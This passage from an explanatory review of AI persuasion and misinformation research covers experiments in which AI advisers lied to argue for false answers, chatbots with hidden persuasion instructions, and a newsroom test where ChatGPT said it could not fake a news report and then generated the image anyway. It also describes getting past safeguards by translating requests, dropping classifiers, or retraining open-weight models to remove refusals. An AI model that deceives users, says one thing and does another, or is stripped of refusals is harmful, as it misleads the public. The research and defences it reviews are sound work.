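| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. Feedback helped, but 61% of unsure participants still followed an adviser after seeing it fail four times.

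Participants who received feedback could tell that the adviser was often wrong, but not why. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the adviser's instructions were to argue for the wrong answers.

Participants were also more likely to accept a falsehood from an adviser with an accurate record than from one with a poor record. In Experiment 1, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 96% of participants to accept a false fifth answer, though this group had only 24 people. But most of this trust did not depend on a record. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before GPT-5 had any record, 83% of participants who disagreed with it changed their answer.

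### When truth is more persuasive

Jones and colleagues also looked for a truth advantage, meaning greater success when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. They pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. The advantage depended on how confident participants were in their original answers:

| Participant's confidence | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer |
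|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These values come from a statistical model fitted to the conversations. They suggest that people resist a falsehood mainly when they are already sure of the truth. This could explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage for truth, since all their participants were undecided.

Confidence in their own answers doesn't reliably protect people from being misled. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

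Some falsehoods were hard even for a model to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it reaches half its final size on day nine. Advisers instructed to argue for day five gave up that position in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the puzzles that caused the most trouble. GPT-5.2, by contrast, resisted promoting conspiracy theories, so whether a model argues for a falsehood may depend on the subject as well as the model version.

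Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, and the difference between its two rates could be due to chance. If better persuaders can make either side convincing, the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models improve.

The advisers rarely relied on paltering (misleading someone with true statements). When they argued for a wrong answer, the AI advisers made false statements in 94% of conversations. Across all conversations, only 1.4% contained a misleading statement but no false one, though this figure is uncertain because human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Models seem to lie when they are allowed to, at least on puzzles where few true facts support the wrong answer.

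The experiments had other limits. Most participants were students, none earned money for correct answers, and few people have strong feelings about physics puzzles. Five short conversations also provide less experience than months of ordinary use. The results show that people can fail to notice a consistently bad adviser, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

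In all these experiments, participants agreed to sit through the argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, because people must first receive a message and then accept it. In simplified form,

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who receive the message} \times \text{average effect on those people}$$

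If a conversation raises belief in a false claim by 12 points but only 1% of people have that conversation, the average rise across the population is 0.12 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

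| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Words about basic income in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the whole covert campaign. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen it partly because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the participants with the altered chatbot had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never encountered the subject, and it appeared in only about 3.4% of conversations.

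Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives about 0.068 standard deviations for those who heard it, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker message accounts for roughly a factor of five. A passing mention contains far fewer facts than a conversation devoted to the subject, and its effect may fade before anyone measures it.

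The chatbot could persuade people when they gave it their attention. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later.

Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because participants who used the altered version were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A more forceful campaign would probably have persuaded more people but also alerted more of them to the attempt.

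### Is attention the real limit?

A common objection to fears about AI misinformation is that attention limits its influence more than supply does, and these results support it. People can already find more false stories than they could ever read, so cheaper and better ones may change little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own persuasion experiments, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. Velez and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of conversations on their site concerned the 2026 midterm elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon and sees more danger in a steady erosion of trust in institutions.

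The misleading vaccine headlines on Facebook also fit this view, since they were influential mainly because they reached many people, and writing them didn't require a language model.

But the objection does not apply to people who raise a subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft has already given the subject their attention, so the conversation can resemble those in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. A popular website or political group also has an audience, and could use a model to make its falsehoods more convincing.

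Velez and colleagues also tested a single policy opinion, not a false factual claim, and used deliberately restrained instructions. They expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues, but acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of relying on instructions. They add that small effects could still matter in a close election.

Limited attention also restricts corrections. However persuasive a chatbot is in an experiment, it will talk few people out of a conspiracy theory if people seldom discuss the theory with it.

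## Safeguards for models that can persuade

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can often talk them into one too, so its effects depend heavily on the people around it. Developers control what the model will write, and deployers, the companies and campaigns that put it in front of the public, control what users learn about it. Readers decide what to believe, and researchers decide what to publish.

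### Fake news on request

In a test published in August 2026, the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake posts in the style of real news outlets. Schäfer's *Fake News* describes the test's eight false claims, which included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Russian declaration of war, and stories about vaccines and election fraud. The testers focused on Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, and spot-checked other outlets.

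| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Made most of the fakes at once and most of the rest after simple workarounds, with the most convincing results |
| Gemini | Complied readily, but with visible errors |
| Copilot | Complied, but added a small "AI-Generated" label |
| Meta AI | Made a single graphic, without the false claim |

In one run described in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help present an unsupported claim as real news, then generated the image anyway. ChatGPT imitated Tagesschau and the tabloid *Bild* but not the *New York Times* or the BBC, which Gemini did imitate. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but said that it keeps improving its safeguards and that its policies forbid deception.

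CORRECTIV warns that other prompts or outlets could give different results, so the test is not a ranking. But Sommerhalder (2026), in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT*, reports that a similar test with Swiss outlets also found weaknesses mainly in ChatGPT.

The testers asked for graphics and screenshots, not full articles, and supplied the false claims themselves, so their results are better evidence about forging a source than about writing a persuasive story. Pictures may also be a general weak point. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises a study by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots rejected well-known election conspiracy theories but often got details wrong. But image generators produced convincing election fakes.

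### Refusals to write false text

A chatbot that rejects a myth when a user asks about it may still write a post supporting it when told to. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that eight of ten models, including GPT-5.5, never refused to write a post supporting a fabricated claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 3. One likely reason is that a newly invented claim is not in a model's training data, so the model has little basis for recognising it as false.

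Refusals are more common when the request itself is suspicious. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested requests for arguments that rely on fallacies, sending each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt to every model five times. GPT-5.5 refused all five times in 48% of the combinations, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 40%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. GPT-5.5 made the same decision all five times in about 93% of the combinations, so resending a refused request unchanged would rarely help.

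Translating a request can change how often a model complies. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected false claims that had circulated in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for news articles. They translated each request into eight languages, and native speakers judged whether the models complied. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the requested articles about Cameroon when the request was in English, 93% when it was in French and all of them when it was in Urdu. Llama 3.3 wrote 68% of the articles about the United States when the request was in English, but at least 97% of the articles about every region when it was in Nepali.

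The group then filled the same templates with names from 195 countries. In English, Llama's compliance ranged from about 65% for Australia to 83% for Eswatini and was generally higher for poorer countries. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are of historical interest, but the pattern is a useful warning for developers who test their safeguards mainly in English and on American politics.

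### Filters and fact-checks before writing

A developer can also screen requests with a separate classifier. Khan and colleagues ran their requests through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The first two flagged few. The third flagged 43% in English but only 9% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Most of the improvement came from a new category for defamation, which covers false claims about particular people. A request for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency doesn't defame anyone, so it fits none of the classifier's categories well.

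Checking the claim itself worked better. In another test, a program turned each request into a web search, retrieved five documents and let the model write only if they supported the claim. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%. But the program also blocked many of the 400 true claims that the group had collected for comparison, because it rejected claims that the documents merely failed to confirm. Accuracy was usually highest for searches in the region's own language, but it stayed low in Igbo, which is little used on the web.

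Khan and colleagues suggest that models should write news only when reliable sources confirm it, with exceptions for verified journalists. This would stop many fabricated stories. It would also deny other users help with a true story that no outlet has covered yet, such as a resident's account of a local flood. Someone would have to decide who counts as a journalist, which is a dangerous power in countries where the government licenses the press.

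GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that better refusals are possible. Constraining a model to be truthful can also weaken its arguments for falsehoods. Both safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model.

### Why these safeguards do not bind open models

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. Every request passes through the developer's filters, and the developer can monitor accounts, ban users and update the model to fix weaknesses.

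Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid all of this:

- Input and output classifiers are separate programs, so the user can simply leave them out.
- A truth constraint in the instructions disappears when the user writes different instructions.
- Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but the user can weaken them with further training or by steering the activations.
- The developer can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

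Such a user may lose little persuasive power, because in the British experiments on political persuasion, a small open model that used a reward model to choose its replies was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Safeguards on hosted models can still prevent harm, because many people will use whatever tool is most convenient. In July 2026, a fake Tagesschau report linking Russia to an attack on a Pride parade in Berlin spread on four social networks, and its maker had apparently used ordinary ChatGPT. A well-funded propaganda operation is harder to stop, because it could switch to an open model if a hosted one refused. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since propagandists began using generative AI.

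### Labels and watermarks

Deployers can mark a text as machine-written with a visible label or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that a program can detect later.

A common kind of watermark uses the same step as word-by-word steering. At each position, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary at random into two halves. The program slightly raises the logits of one half, the "favoured" tokens, before it picks a token. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens written without the watermark, about half should be favoured by chance. If the count is $g$, the detector computes

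$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

which is the number of standard deviations between the count and what chance would produce. Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 70%. A text of 200 tokens then has about 140 favoured tokens instead of 100, which gives a $z$ of 5.7. Chance would produce this less than once in ten million texts. A post of 12 tokens would have about 8 favoured tokens instead of 6, and nearly one in five ordinary posts has at least that many. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on short posts.

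A strong watermark pattern is good evidence that a particular program wrote the text. The absence of a pattern proves little, because the writer may have used an open model without a watermark or had another model paraphrase the text. Neither result shows whether the text is true, because a chatbot's correct and incorrect answers about a voting deadline carry the same watermark.

European law now requires some of this labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. It also requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, though systems already on the market may have longer to comply under a transition period that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has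 reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. None of these duties concerns whether the text is true.

### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Labelling a chatbot as AI may not make it less persuasive either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect:

1. Each of 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100.
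2. They learned that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them, and saw one of three versions of the page.
3. They exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal.
4. They rated their support again.

The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone, and it had no information about which version of the page a participant had seen.

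| Disclosure | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's position, method and instruction to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% recalled it afterwards, but it added little to what they already knew. In every group, at least 98% said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

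Disclosing the intent halved the effect. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The estimated effect was smaller on all 60 issues, but the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, which makes the results look more consistent than the raw data.

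The disclosure combined several pieces of information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. All participants already knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot, so learning that it had been told to hide its goal may have caused much of the distrust. A bland notice such as "This chatbot supports the policy" might have less effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that they tested one model and one style of persuasion, on issues chosen because earlier participants had been easy to persuade. People may also stop paying attention to such notices once they see them every day.

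The result concerns policy opinions, so it is only indirectly relevant to false factual claims. A dishonest deployer also has an incentive to misdescribe a chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but do not cover chatbots.

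Disclosure can hinder honest persuaders too. A health service that used a chatbot to correct vaccine myths would have to reveal its aim, and might become less persuasive and lose some goodwill. That seems acceptable, because the reader learns something true and relevant whether or not the persuader is honest. But disclosure weakens persuasion in general, not only the persuasion that spreads falsehoods.

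### Teaching readers the common tactics

Many claims reach readers before anyone has checked them. One response is to teach people the persuasion techniques common in misinformation, but this could make them suspicious of everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news. Training that makes people equally more doubtful of true and false news could therefore do more harm than good.

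Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers then merged the resulting labels, about 28,000 different ones, into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, manipulated information in 34% and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear appeared together more often than expected by chance.

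These percentages come from claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, 76% of which were false, so they do not show that the same strategies are rare in accurate news. A true report about an approaching hurricane also cites authorities and frightens its readers. The full briefing therefore added a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not prove that a claim is false.

In July 2026, 749 American adults read the full briefing, part of it, a simple prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. They then rated 20 short claims about recent events from 1 to 7 for believability. Seven claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The main measure was the discernment gap:

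$$\text{gap} = \text{average rating of true claims} - \text{average rating of false claims}$$

Someone who rates true claims 5 and false claims 3.5 on average has a gap of 1.5. If that person becomes equally suspicious of both, the gap stays the same, so the group also compared the ratings of true claims alone.

The full briefing raised the average gap by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. It raised the gap by 0.42 points (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80) on subjects that participants called unfamiliar, and by close to zero on familiar ones.

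The study found no sign of general cynicism. The average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the test could rule out a fall of more than 0.3 standard deviations. The rating of false claims, however, fell by about 0.23 points with the full briefing.

So the title's claim about cynicism has better support than its claim about sharper judgement, at least for people. The gain on unfamiliar subjects is promising, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected their answers. Also, 15% of people in the long-briefing groups dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts.

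The briefing had a much larger effect on language models that judged the same claims. GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.77 to 2.06. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap on unfamiliar claims rose from 0.88 to 1.96 when it received the list of strategies with the reminder. When it received the list alone, the gap fell to 0.44, and the model rated true claims as less believable. A platform that used such a list without the reminder to screen posts automatically could suppress accurate news.

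The claims in these tests were typically under 20 words. The most persuasive chatbots instead offer many specific facts in a calm tone, with little of the fear and conspiracy central to the playbook. It is unclear whether the briefing would help someone in such a conversation.

### Checking a chatbot's answer

Readers can also check what a chatbot tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each sent it one question and received a wrong answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some received it in a conversational style and others in a plainer one. The page offered one of four verification options:

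- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- an optional button that checked the answer against evidence
- a button that users had to click before they could continue

People found the conversational version more credible, even when the answer was absurd. The warning icon did not change this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half did when given the choice.

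Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so the tool may not fully explain their lower trust. Still, the finding is consistent with the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, in which people learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they found out that its answers were wrong. Both suggest that a warning about possible errors reduces trust less than evidence of a particular error. A required check would reach more people than an optional one, but it would also interrupt everyone who had received a correct answer.

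### What researchers publish

Researchers who build or study persuasive systems have to decide whether publishing their work would help defenders more than attackers, and in 2019 two groups gave opposite answers.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

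*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued for releasing strong text generators because defenders need them to detect generated text. The paper's model, Grover, wrote news articles to fit a given headline, and readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Sampling leaves statistical traces in a text, and a model trained in the same way as the generator can learn to recognise them.

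Later events only partly support either side. By withholding the full model, OpenAI gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. But it could not have contained the technology for much longer, because two graduate students published their own model of the same size that August. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, since propagandists rarely disclose which tools they use.

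Grover's high accuracy depended on knowing which generator to look for. A general detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 identified only 26% of AI-written text in the company's own evaluation, and OpenAI withdrew it after six months because of its low accuracy. Detection has also become less useful as a defence against falsehood. In 2019, a machine-written news article was suspicious in itself, but many people now use AI to write honest text.

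Guo and colleagues faced a similar choice with their playbook. To estimate the danger, they had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims with different amounts of guidance, and AI-simulated readers rated the claims' believability from 1 to 7. The average was 2.68 without guidance and 2.94 with the playbook's common combinations of strategies. Fact-checked claims that had actually circulated about the same events averaged 3.13. Giving the simulated readers the full briefing lowered believability by 0.60 on average, more than guidance had raised it. The group did not show the claims to people, partly because it judged 2,000 persuasive falsehoods too many to expose them to.

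The group decided to withhold the labelled collection of claims, the prompts for writing false ones, the 2,000 results and the text of the briefings. Researchers can request them, and the group will judge each request individually. It plans to publish the 280 claims from the main experiments, the ratings and most of its code.

This is more selective than OpenAI's decision in 2019, and the case for it is stronger for the false claims than for the briefing. The 2,000 claims are ready to post and have little defensive use, so restricting them does little harm. The briefing is the defence itself, and if it is available only on request, teachers and platforms can't use it freely and other researchers will find it harder to test. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because the article names the main strategies and their combinations, the original fact-checks are available elsewhere, and a capable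 model could label them again. The experience with GPT-2 suggests that withholding something so easy to reproduce mostly just delays misuse.

### A threshold for misinformation

Developers must also decide when a model is too risky to release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) proposes one for misinformation that a model produces without anyone intending to deceive. A risk would be intolerable if the model's false output caused immediate, severe harm that rapid spread could make worse. The paper's example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic, which can harm both the people who believe it and those they infect.

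This threshold depends on consequences, but before release a developer can test only the model. Raman and colleagues point out that the same error rate may be harmless in a tool for writing fiction and dangerous on a social network. They recommend estimating how severe and reversible the harm would be and how far the falsehood could spread. For spread, they mention a six-level scale that runs from a falsehood confined to one community on one platform to one that provokes a policy response or similar reaction. Nobody can observe a falsehood's level until it is circulating, and even then it is hard to prove that it caused a particular harm.

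They therefore suggest separate limits for each use, stricter for medicine than for advice on house plants. One standard they cite for health products is 95% reliability, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A model could meet it by answering 59 randomly chosen questions without an error, because a model that was right only 95% of the time would manage this less than once in 20 attempts:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

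A model that is 95% reliable still gives 50,000 wrong answers in a million. An error limit that seems strict for one device may be far too loose for a chatbot that answers medical questions all day.

Deliberate persuasion would need a different threshold, and the ability to persuade is a poor basis for one. A threshold based on that ability would penalize models that are good at correcting falsehoods, and the eight-week experiment in covert persuasion suggests that laboratory results can greatly overstate a chatbot's everyday influence. Compliance is easier to test before release, since a developer can measure how often a model agrees to promote known falsehoods, in many languages and wordings, and set a maximum rate. For an open-weight model, the test would have to include versions that users had retrained to remove refusals.
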